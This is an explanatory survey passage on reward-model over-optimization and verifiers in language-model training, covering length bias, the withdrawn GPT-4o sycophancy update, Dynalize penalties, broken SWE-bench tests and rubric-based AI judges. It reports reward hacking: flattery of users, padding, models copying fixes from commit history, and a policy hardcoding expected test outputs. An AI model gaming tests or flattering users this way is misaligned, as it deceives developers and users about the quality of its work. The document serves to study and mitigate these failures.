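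Generative reward models can also be over-optimized. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, with a 32-billion-parameter gold model trained on Reddit votes. Some of their reward models reasoned before choosing between two stories, and others gave only a verdict. They trained the policies with a version of DPO that collects new verdicts on the policy's latest stories throughout training.

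The reasoning models were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories, but the verdict-only models produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. When the policy and the reward model both had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained against the reasoning model rose to a gold Elo rating, calculated from wins in pairwise comparisons, of 803 and then fell to 501. A policy trained against the same reward model before that model had learned any preferences ended higher, at 542. The policy trained against the verdict-only model peaked at 961. Some partly trained versions of the reasoning model were also better reward models than the finished version, despite being less accurate.

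This doesn't show that reasoning makes reward models easier to exploit, because Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds differently. The reasoning models learned through reinforcement learning and the verdict-only models through supervised fine-tuning. The gold model was also a verdict-only model trained with supervised fine-tuning, so it may share blind spots with the verdict-only reward models, which did better. A small follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The result on size is easier to interpret. Larger verdict-only reward models kept improving the policy, even when they were bigger than the policy itself.

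### Length

The most thoroughly measured shortcut is length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets, and responses became longer on all three. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains machine-generated conversations.

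The researchers grouped responses of similar length and compared rewards within each group to find out how much of the higher reward came from length alone. They also trained policies without a learned reward model, using a reward based only on length. This reward was highest at a target length and fell evenly on either side. For WebGPT, the target was 156 tokens, so a 156-token answer earned 1 point and a 78-token answer earned half a point.

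| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens, before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length reward only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The win rates come from language models simulating human annotators, which may also favor long answers, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length alone won 56% of comparisons with answers averaging 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48%, with an average of 141 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty helped by discouraging repetitive padding, which would have moved the policy far from its starting model. The policy may instead have learned to write longer answers by being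 more descriptive. Without the penalty, the win rate on RLCD dropped from 64% to 51%.

The researchers traced most of the problem to the reward models, whose scores correlated with answer length at between 0.55 and 0.72. When they balanced the WebGPT training data so that longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. Much of what this model had learned was apparently to prefer longer answers. The models were small and fairly weak, and developers have worked on the problem since.

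Some developers have overcorrected for reward models' preference for long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one Amazon used for Rufus-Air and the leader on RewardBench 2. Each chose between a wrong answer to a grade-school math problem and a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older reward model picked the correct answer far more often when it was padded. Several newer ones picked it less often when it was padded, and could prefer a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty.

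Fein and colleagues had some success editing the reward model's hidden state. They averaged the hidden states for padded answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and removed the resulting direction before the last layer computed the score. This reduced the biases toward length, hedging and answer position without a significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. It didn't work well for sycophancy or a preference for particular language models' writing style, which seem too complicated for a single direction to capture.

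*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias tends to push the policy toward exploiting others. It cites a study by Bu and colleagues in which two methods for removing length bias made reward models less accurate overall. On prompts where annotators preferred the longer response, the failure rate more than doubled.

Developers can also leave the reward model unchanged and penalize length during training. If they add a fixed bonus for short responses, the policy can get it by giving a short, bad answer. Multiplying the reward by a factor that favors brevity avoids this, because a response with zero reward still receives zero however short it is. In experiments for *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), adding length terms to the reward made policies worse at the task at every strength tested, while a multiplied version let them keep improving.

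### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI completed the rollout of an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27. It began restoring the previous version the next day and finished about 24 hours later.

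OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company says it had focused too much on short-term feedback in the update and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a more detailed post published on May 2, says the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and published no experiments that separate the causes.

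OpenAI's automated evaluations had generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. But in a test with a small share of users, people seemed to like the update, so OpenAI launched it. Such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so flattery that earned a higher reward from the new signal in training could also improve the test results.

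Gao and colleagues' experiments could not capture this kind of error. A reward model that predicted every user's rating perfectly would still have taught GPT-4o to flatter users who rate flattery highly, so more comparisons or a larger reward model would not have fixed the problem.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, let volunteers try some updates early, and offer users more control over ChatGPT's personality.

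### KL penalties and early stopping

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early. A stronger penalty kept the policy closer to its starting model, but at any given distance from that model, the gold score was the same as without a penalty. The proxy score was higher, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

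Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL penalty on WebGPT, which cut the average response from 230 tokens to 120. Their simulated annotators preferred these responses to those from ordinary PPO only 45% of the time. But the penalty made their length-only reward useful on RLCD. The penalty seems better at keeping a policy's text coherent than at making a flawed reward model trustworthy.

Early stopping requires a measure of quality independent of the reward model, whose score is still rising when quality peaks. Stopping also ends improvement. Verifiers usually allow much longer training. DeepSeek used preference rewards for only a limited number of steps when training R1, as a later section explains.

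### Ensembles

When several reward models score each response, one model's mistakenly high score has less effect. Suppose four reward models score a response at 1 and a fifth wrongly scores it at 6. The average is 2, and the lowest score is 1. Using the lowest score, or otherwise marking a response down when the models disagree, is called conservative aggregation.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) is one of the main early studies of this approach. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), a review, reports that conservative aggregation can substantially reduce over-optimization, especially when the labels are noisy. Ensembles help less with mistakes that all members share. If all five reward models overrate long replies, even the lowest score will be too high.

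*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) reports that the reward models in an ensemble often make the same mistakes. Ensembles beat a single reward model, and they worked better when their members were pretrained separately from different random starting points than when the members differed only in fine-tuning. But even separately pretrained members had similar weaknesses, which policies still learned to exploit. Pretraining several language models just to build an ensemble would also be very expensive for most developers.

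### Fresh comparisons during training

Developers can also pause, have people compare the policy's latest responses, and train a new reward model on the results. The new reward model has then seen the kind of response the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and the coefficients stay the same. Each round adds (d/k) × (α − β × log(d/k)) to the gold score, so all k rounds together give:

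gold score = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

Retraining the reward model over k rounds, instead of using one reward model throughout, gives a gain of β × d × log k, so going from one round to four adds as much as going from four to 16. This prediction rests on simplifying assumptions, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. According to the survey, later experiments by Wolf and colleagues fit the general pattern. Retraining the reward model on updated feedback slowed over-optimization, but each additional round helped less.

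### Penalties written during training

Dynalize, a method published in October 2026, adds penalties for bad habits as they appear. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, developed it at the health company Sword Health with researchers in Lisbon. The reward for each response is:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × (number of penalties the response triggers)

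A counseling reply that scores 1.3 and triggers two penalties therefore earns 0.3, less than a reply that scores 0.9 and triggers none.

Every five training steps, the language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent rollouts and their scores. It looks for flaws in the responses that scored above average for their prompt, because training reinforces those. It can add one penalty at a time and needs evidence from at least two prompts to do so. It must describe the penalty precisely enough for a judge to check it on a single response. A smaller language model checks every rollout against the current list of penalties. The system drops a penalty when none of the sampled rollouts trigger it any more.

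Baldo and colleagues tested Dynalize on two tasks, training a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on each. In clinical counseling, the policy wrote the next reply to a patient, and the reward model had been trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. They measured quality with MindEval, a benchmark of simulated counseling conversations scored from 1 to 6. In creative writing, the policy wrote short stories, and the reward model had been trained on human preferences between stories. The benchmark for this task was EQ-Bench Creative Writing, scored out of 100. The reward model scores in the table are averages over the last quarter of training.

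| Task and reward | Benchmark peak | Benchmark at step 200 | Reward model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counseling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the policies earned higher scores from the reward model but ended up giving worse responses. Stopping at the best checkpoint would have recovered nearly three-quarters of the final difference on both tasks. However, a developer would need a good benchmark to find that checkpoint, and Dynalize also reached a higher peak.

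The policies trained without penalties began to repeat certain words conspicuously often. The share of counseling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Repetition also increased in the policies' reasoning, even though the reward model never scored it. By the end, 59% of the reasoning for stories contained the name of the Reddit forum that the prompts came from, up from 1%.

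Opening a reply with "Okay" is a problem only when most replies do it, and a reward model that scores one reply at a time cannot detect that. Under Dynalize, the habit grew just as fast until GLM 5.2 wrote a penalty that covered it. Other penalties covered asking several questions at once, explaining unprompted how a technique affects the nervous system, and writing stories in which the villain immediately changes sides.

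In one test conversation, the patient says all they can do about their stress is pray. The policy trained without penalties opens with "Okay", sums up the patient's troubles, and asks whether they want to talk about something else or keep going. The Dynalize policy asks what the patient prays for when thinking about their ill grandfather.

Baldo and colleagues also tested two other possible remedies in counseling. In one, the policy held whole conversations with a simulated patient. The reward model's input then included the policy's earlier replies, so it could in principle have given the repetition a lower score, but MindEval scores still rose and then fell.

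They then retrained the reward model using the habits they had discovered. They paired high-scoring responses that triggered no penalties with responses to the same prompts that triggered at least one, which added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000 or so. The reward model's test accuracy hardly changed, rising from 78.48% to 78.61%. A new policy trained against it again improved and then got worse, mostly through different habits. This is strong evidence against patching a reward model once and assuming it is safe to optimize. It is weaker evidence against collecting fresh comparisons, because the new labels came from the penalties and the old reward model, not from psychologists comparing the new responses.

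Dynalize can penalize a habit only after the habit has appeared, and checking every rollout takes extra compute. It also lets a language model override preferences that came from psychologists. For example, it penalizes the counselor for introducing an observation with a phrase like "tell me if this misses the mark" and for reassuring patients that an exercise needn't be done perfectly, though a psychologist might have good reasons to like both habits.

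GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patients in MindEval and judged the conversations, so the benchmark results could reflect its own preferences. Baldo and colleagues had two other language models judge the same conversations. Those models put Dynalize's lead late in training at 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 from GLM 5.2. A bias peculiar to GLM 5.2 is therefore unlikely to explain the lead, but language models may share preferences that psychologists don't.

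## Programmatic verifiers and how they differ from reward models

If a program can check whether a response is right, a developer doesn't need to predict what people would think of it. The most common verifiers check mathematical answers, run code, or test whether a response meets stated constraints. Each kind can reject a good response or accept a bad one.

### Mathematical answers

Developers usually ask the policy to end in a fixed format, often with the answer in a box, so that the program can find it. The program extracts the answer, strips stray punctuation, and compares it with a reference answer. The simplest programs compare the two character by character. Better ones parse both as mathematics and test whether they are equal.

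Both steps can reject correct answers. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, *Tülu 3* took the last number in the response as the answer, so the correct reply "Your refund is $125 and will arrive within 5 days" counts as 5 and scores zero. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the *Tülu 3* evaluation program looked for the answer in three ways, because models often ignored the requested format. This sometimes raised scores by up to 10 points compared with looking for one format. The comparison can fail too. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives the example of a program that rejects 1/e² − 1/6 because the reference answer is written as the equivalent (6 − e²)/(6e²).

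A program that checks only the final answer can also accept bad reasoning. Suppose the assistant tells the refund customer that her five months cost $23 each, subtracts $115 from $240, and arrives at $125. The price is $20 a month and the reply leaves out the cancellation fee, but the two mistakes offset each other, so the refund is correct and the program accepts it.

### Code

The verifier scores code by extracting it from the response and running it in an isolated environment on test inputs whose correct outputs are known. The reward can be all or nothing, or the share of tests passed. Plesner and colleagues used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. A program that passed two tests scored two-thirds of a point, one that crashed scored zero, and a response without a properly marked code block lost a quarter of a point.

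A few tests can't cover every input. If the task is to write a function that recognizes leap years and the tests try only 2020, 2021 and 2024, a function that just checks whether the year is divisible by four will pass, even though it wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. Tests can also reject correct code. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project whose instructions called for a single space, but the hidden test accepted only two spaces.

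### Stated constraints

Requests often contain requirements that a program can check, such as a maximum length or a word to include. The developer writes a small function for each type of constraint and attaches the right function, with its settings, to each prompt. *Tülu 3* introduces a test with more unusual constraints, such as an emoji at the end of every sentence, or words that start with successive letters of the alphabet.

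Suppose a company wants replies of exactly three sentences that mention the refund at least twice. The reply "Refund. Refund. No." meets both requirements. A program that counts periods may reject a good three-sentence reply that begins "Dr. Lee approved your refund", because the period after "Dr." brings its count to four.

### Tülu 3 and the name RLVR

*Tülu 3* named RLVR but acknowledged that others had already trained models this way on math alone. The Allen Institute's team collected 7,473 prompts from GSM8K, 7,500 from MATH and 14,973 instructions with checkable constraints. A response earned 10 points if it passed the check and 0 if it didn't. The team chose 10 after pilot experiments and did not tune it further. They kept the KL penalty and the PPO algorithm from RLHF, and started from models they had already trained on preferences with DPO.

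| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| IFEval (checkable constraints) | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Safety, average of six tests | 87.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Average of all tests | 64.4 | 64.8 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

The smaller model improved on all three kinds of task it was trained on, while the larger one hardly changed. Some runs of the smaller model reached 89.4 on GSM8K but tended to do worse elsewhere.

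When the team also added a reward model's score to the verifier's, GSM8K results were worse and averages were noisier than with the verifier alone. However, training worked best when the team built PPO's value model from a reward model.

### Mellum 2, trained without a reward model

*Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent recipe from JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Mellum 2 is an open coding model with 12 billion parameters, of which it uses 2.5 billion for each token. JetBrains trained it with supervised fine-tuning and then RLVR, without RLHF. The stated reason is that a program could unambiguously check the answer to every training prompt, so JetBrains didn't need a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal".

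The two versions of Mellum 2 each used about 260,000 prompts, almost nine times as many as *Tülu 3*. They cover far more than math and short instructions:

- For code in 12 languages, the reward is the share of tests that pass.
- For requests for structured data, a program checks that the output has the required fields and types.
- For office tasks that involve calendars and email, the verifier replays the policy's actions and compares the result with the correct final state.
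- For about a hundred kinds of puzzle, each kind has its own checking program.

The system gives zero to a response it can't score, but retries if the verifier is temporarily unavailable. Otherwise, good responses would get zeros during an outage, and the policy would be trained against them.

Kojic and colleagues also list an AI judge for free-form outputs among the services that scored responses, but they don't say how many prompts used it. So Mellum 2 shows that a developer can leave out preference-trained reward models, but its training may not have relied on programs alone. The argument about noise is also one-sided, because Mellum 2's math verifier uses strict matching, which can reject a correct answer for being written differently.

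### Broken tests in coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro are benchmarks in which a model changes a real software project and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped recommending it in February 2026, after auditing 138 tasks, out of 500, that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. This is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, though some reports give the 59.4% as a share of all 500. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the tests required particular implementation details or checked functions that the task didn't mention.

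OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too. An automated screen had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents examined each flagged task and a researcher made the final decisions, confirming 200 as flawed. Five experienced developers reviewed the same tasks and judged 249 of them flawed. The two reviews agreed on 74% of the cases, so even experts sometimes disagree about whether a test is fair.

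Some of the flawed tests were too strict or depended on requirements the task didn't state. Others were so shallow that incomplete solutions passed, and some task descriptions were misleading. The tests came from real projects, whose developers had written them to check one specific change and hadn't needed to allow for other valid ways of making it.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27% to 34% of the tasks are flawed, a model with that score must have passed some of the flawed ones, even if it solved every sound task. Shallow tests could explain this, or models could be remembering the original fixes, as OpenAI had observed on SWE-bench Verified.

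Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail, including any hidden requirements its tests assume. The same information would be useful for training data, where a bad test can change how the policy writes code rather than just distort a benchmark score.

### How much error training tolerates

Plesner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 MBPP problems and falsified some of the test results. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, they inverted the results for all its rollouts with a fixed probability, so that every pass became a fail and every fail became a pass. With unaltered results, the average score on 90 other problems rose from 49% to 89%. Inverting the results up to 20% of the time lowered the final score by less than one percentage point, and inverting them 30% of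 the time lowered it by about two. At 40% and above, the score dropped substantially.

Training still works despite this because an inverted group has exactly the opposite advantages, so it pushes the policy in the wrong direction as hard as a correctly scored group pushes it in the right one. If 20% of the groups are inverted, the average push is still in the right direction, at 80% − 20% = 60% of its normal strength. At 50%, the pushes cancel out.

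The results are imprecise. For 20% inversions, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The form of the errors also mattered. Inverting 10% of individual test results independently lowered the final score from 88.4% to 85.2%, while inverting 10% of whole groups left it at 88.3%. Errors in individual results can change which rollout in a group looks best. But the comparison includes only two runs with individual errors.

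Plesner and colleagues sampled new errors each time a problem came up, so the errors partly averaged out. A wrong reference answer instead repeats the same error every time. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter math model with wrong reference answers. Accuracy fell by 1.5% when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8% when all of them were. The model trained with only wrong answers did about as well as one rewarded for putting anything in a box.

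Earlier studies had reported much smaller losses from training on supposedly wrong answers. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers in one widely discussed dataset were right. Once they removed these, the average training reward was 149% higher with wrong answers than with correct ones. The wrong answers were the model's own earlier mistakes, which it easily repeated. A rising reward can therefore be a sign that the policy is learning the verifier's errors.

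They also tested the effect of errors that people had made. In a random sample of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, they found and corrected mistakes in 372. Training on the uncorrected examples instead of the corrected ones lowered the accuracy of five base models by 5% to 12%.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, distinguish the rate at which a verifier accepts wrong answers, a, from the rate at which it rejects correct ones, b. If both are known, a simple formula corrects the reward:

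corrected reward = (reward − a) ÷ (1 − a − b)

If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the reward is 1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a fail. The average reward is then 1 for a correct answer, which passes 80% of the time, and 0 for a wrong answer, which passes 10% of the time.

They then simulated a verifier whose errors depended on the format of the answer. It accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of correct answers in standard formats and 45% of those in other formats. It always gave the same response the same verdict. Without correction, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy scored 17.6% across six math tests after training, down from 20.3% before. With two versions of the correction, it scored 31.2% and 31.9%.

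However, Zhu and Kang tried one of these corrections with half the reference answers wrong, and it did no better than ordinary GRPO. Adjusting for an average error rate doesn't identify which questions have wrong reference answers.

The flaws that OpenAI found in coding tests also repeat, so 20% shouldn't be taken as a safe error rate for them. If the OpenLibrary task were used in training and every rollout followed the instructions, they would all fail that test. If this were the only test, the policy would learn nothing from the task. But if one rollout happened to use two spaces, training would reinforce it for ignoring the instructions.

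### Verifiers and reward models compared

| | Programmatic verifier | Preference-trained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Correct answers, tests or constraints that a program can check | Human choices between responses |
| What a score means | The response passed the check, or passed a share of the checks | People would probably prefer it to a lower-scoring response to the same prompt |
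| Where errors come from | Wrong reference answers, missing or overly strict tests, failed extraction | Annotators' mistakes and biases, unfamiliar responses, traits of the starting model |
| Errors as the policy changes | The rules stay the same, but the policy can learn to exploit gaps in them | Errors often grow as responses move away from the training data |
| Cost per score | Usually very low, higher for large test suites | A pass through a language model, or a written judgment |
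| Useful length of training | Often long, but quality can still fall | Usually limited by over-optimization |
| Tasks covered | Those with a result that a program can check | Almost any task on which people can compare responses |

A pass means the same kind of thing for every prompt, so developers can compare pass rates across prompts. But when scores can only be 0 or 1, all the rollouts in a group often get the same score. JetBrains generated about 1.5 times as many rollouts as it needed and discarded the groups with identical rewards.

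Comparing two numbers takes almost no computation. Running software tests takes more infrastructure, and JetBrains kept its verifiers on separate machines. AI judges that apply rubrics, sometimes called semi-verifiable rewards, vary widely in price. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cost of grading 1,000 health tasks at between $0.08 and $133, depending on the judge and how it was used.

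The difference in how long training can run is real but easy to exaggerate. Mellum 2 was trained without a KL penalty to hold it near its starting model, and Kojic and colleagues report that large open projects have generally dropped the penalty. But in *Tülu 3*, average scores across all tests fell as the policy moved further from its starting point, and the team chose checkpoints from before the end of training. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 66% on new problems and ended at 51%, even though the tests used to score its answers during training were correct. A verifier can keep scoring the training problems accurately while the policy gets worse at others.

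### Can a policy hack a verifier?

Plesner and colleagues claim that checks on math and code carry less risk of reward hacking than learned reward models. This is plausible, because a confident tone or neat headings can't make a program accept the wrong number. But a policy can still pass a check without doing what the developer wanted, so the claim people sometimes make that verifiers can't be hacked is too strong.

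The research firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because, as The Decoder reports, some models had copied the correct solution from the project's commit history. The copied code worked and passed the tests, but the models had not solved the problem themselves. This happened during evaluation, but the same shortcut would have received full reward in training.

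A policy that discovers a shortcut can learn it quickly. Suppose a prompt shows the three tests for a function, and one of ten rollouts stores the expected outputs instead of computing them. It passes every time, while each honest attempt has a 20% chance of passing. The average reward for the ten is 0.28, so the shortcut has an advantage of 0.72 and the honest attempts have an average advantage of −0.08. *Tülu 3* also reports over-optimization on its constraint prompts, for which a literal check would accept a response like "Refund. Refund. No."

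Even so, running a program seems safer than having a small language model predict its result. In a single training run, Plesner and colleagues replaced the real tests with a 4-billion-parameter model's predictions of their results. The policy's reward rose, but its true score on new problems peaked at 70% and then fell to 65%. With real tests, the score peaked at 90% and ended at 88%. The researchers say they can't tell from their data exactly how the policy went wrong.

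Verifiers are also easier to repair than reward models. A developer who notices that a function returns stored answers instead of computing them can add hidden tests with new inputs, which such functions will fail. When Baldo and colleagues retrained their counseling reward model on the bad habits they had found, the next policy mostly developed different ones. A policy may also find new gaps in a test suite, but the added tests will still catch the old trick.

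### What a passing response can still get wrong

In the refund example, a verifier that checks only for $125 gives full marks even to a reply that insults the customer. If every rollout in a group gets the amount right, training doesn't favor the polite ones.

If the policy happened to get the amount right more often when it was rude, training would make it ruder, because the verifier measures only accuracy.

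*Tülu 3*'s RLVR stage, which rewarded responses that passed checks on math and constraints, barely changed the models' scores on open-ended chat. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare general responses, the smaller model's win rate went from 33.5% to 34.5%, and the larger model's from 49.6% to 49.8%.

Code has the same problem, because a program can pass every test and still be too tangled for colleagues to maintain. Judgment is even harder to check. If the customer says she is cancelling because the company charged her twice, a good assistant would deal with that before calculating a refund. A verifier that looks for $125 would reward the assistant for ignoring the double charge.

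The company could add more checks, such as a limit on sentence length and a ban on the phrase "you should have". A reply could satisfy both and still sound cold. A friendly reply might break the ban with a sentence like "You should have your money by Friday."

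## AI judges and rubrics as the source of reward

A language model can often detect that a reply sounds cold even when it passes every programmed check. Developers use this ability by having an AI judge label pairs of responses as training data for a reward model, rate rollouts directly during training, or check each rollout against a rubric.

### AI labels for a reward model

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic popularized AI labels with *Constitutional AI* (2022). They gave a language model a fixed set of written principles and had it choose the less harmful of two responses. They kept human labels for helpfulness, trained a reward model on both kinds of label, and then trained the policy against it, as in ordinary RLHF.

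The judge labels the pairs before policy training starts, so the number of judgments doesn't grow with the number of rollouts. Labelling 100,000 pairs takes 100,000 judgments. Nvidia's generative reward model, which wrote 2,048 judgments per training step, reaches that number in 49 steps.

A reward model trained on AI labels can still be over-optimized, and it learns the judge's mistakes instead of the human annotators'. Many reward models now learn from a mixture of human and AI labels. For example, language models relabelled many of the preference pairs in the training data for Skywork-Reward-V2, which Amazon used to train Rufus-Air.

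### Direct ratings

A developer can skip the reward model and have the judge rate each rollout, say from 1 to 10, then rescale the rating to between 0 and 1. To change the standard, the developer only has to edit the judge's instructions. But the judge has to infer what a good answer contains, and it may miss the cancellation fee just as the policy did. Whole-number ratings also produce many ties, which GRPO can't learn from.

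The judge can also compare each rollout with a fixed response, such as one from the starting model, and award 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

With a rubric, the judge answers a series of yes-or-no questions, and a program combines the answers:

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria the response meets ÷ sum of the positive weights

This is the formula for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Criteria with negative weights describe things a response should not do. A rubric for the refund request might look like this:

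| Criterion | Weight | A: curt, correct | B: friendly, wrong | C: friendly, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that the refund is $125 | +5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mentions the $15 fee | +2 | No | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation | +2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Thanks the customer | +1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Promises more than the company owes | −4 | No | Yes | No |
| **Reward** | | **0.5** | **−0.1** | **1.0** |

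The positive weights add up to 10. Reply B earns 2 + 1 − 4 = −1 point, or −0.1 after dividing by 10. Without the negative criterion, its score would have been 0.3.

Some developers instead give points for avoiding each negative criterion and divide by the sum of the weights' absolute values. Rewards then can't fall below zero, and the ones above become 0.64, 0.21 and 1. Standard GRPO would treat both versions identically, because the second only shifts and rescales the first.

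Partial credit makes tied rewards less common. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) calculate that if the reward is always 0 or 1 and a policy succeeds on 10% of its attempts, all eight rollouts for a prompt will fail 43% of the time. In their experiment on rewriting search queries, rewards differed within 6.5% of groups of rollouts under a 0-or-1 reward, compared with 44% under one that combined a rubric with a graded measure of search results.

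A verifier's check is equivalent to a rubric with one criterion. Rubrics can also cover what such a check misses. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalize faulty steps even when the final answer is right. Such a rubric could catch the refund reply whose two mistakes cancelled out.

### Rubrics as Rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this approach at Scale AI with about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. For each question, an OpenAI model used a reference answer to write a rubric, which had 7.5 criteria on average. They then used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on rewards from GPT-4o-mini, which judged 16 rollouts per question.

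One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis over the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with only about 150, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. Under the rubric, an answer earns five points for applying the formula, five for recommending about 150, and four for explaining why the first dose is only partial. A judge with little medical knowledge can check most of these criteria.

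But a rubric can repeat a mistake in the question. One chemistry question asks about "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers", and its rubric gives four points for explaining how immulcifiers work. A response that points out the error could lose those points.

The researchers tried two ways of using the rubrics. In one, the judge checked each criterion and a program added up the weights. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. The second method worked better overall, with relative gains over direct ratings without a rubric of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on multiple-choice science questions. Using one generic rubric for every question worked less well than writing a rubric for each.

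A separate experiment used about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing. Every rubric version in the table used a single rating.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, no reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Direct rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
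| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperformed rating against a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points. Most of the improvement over direct ratings comes from giving the judge the reference answer, and turning that answer into a rubric adds about four points. A model can apparently write rubrics as useful as human-written ones if it has a good answer to work from.

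Importance labels and negative criteria didn't help. Removing the labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the negative criteria left it at 37.2%. The researchers suggest that a model struggles to write useful negative criteria because it has to predict what mistakes another model will make.

GPT-4o-mini provided the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so the policy could have raised its HealthBench score by learning to produce answers this judge rates highly, even if they were no better. This is less of a concern for the multiple-choice results.

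### How good the judge has to be

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues tested whether a better judge produces a better policy. They compared 52 language models as judges of medical answers and chose 12 to provide rewards during training. They trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on HealthBench, and also trained the largest on legal and financial tasks from PRBench. Three expensive models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) served as reference judges and graded the trained policies.

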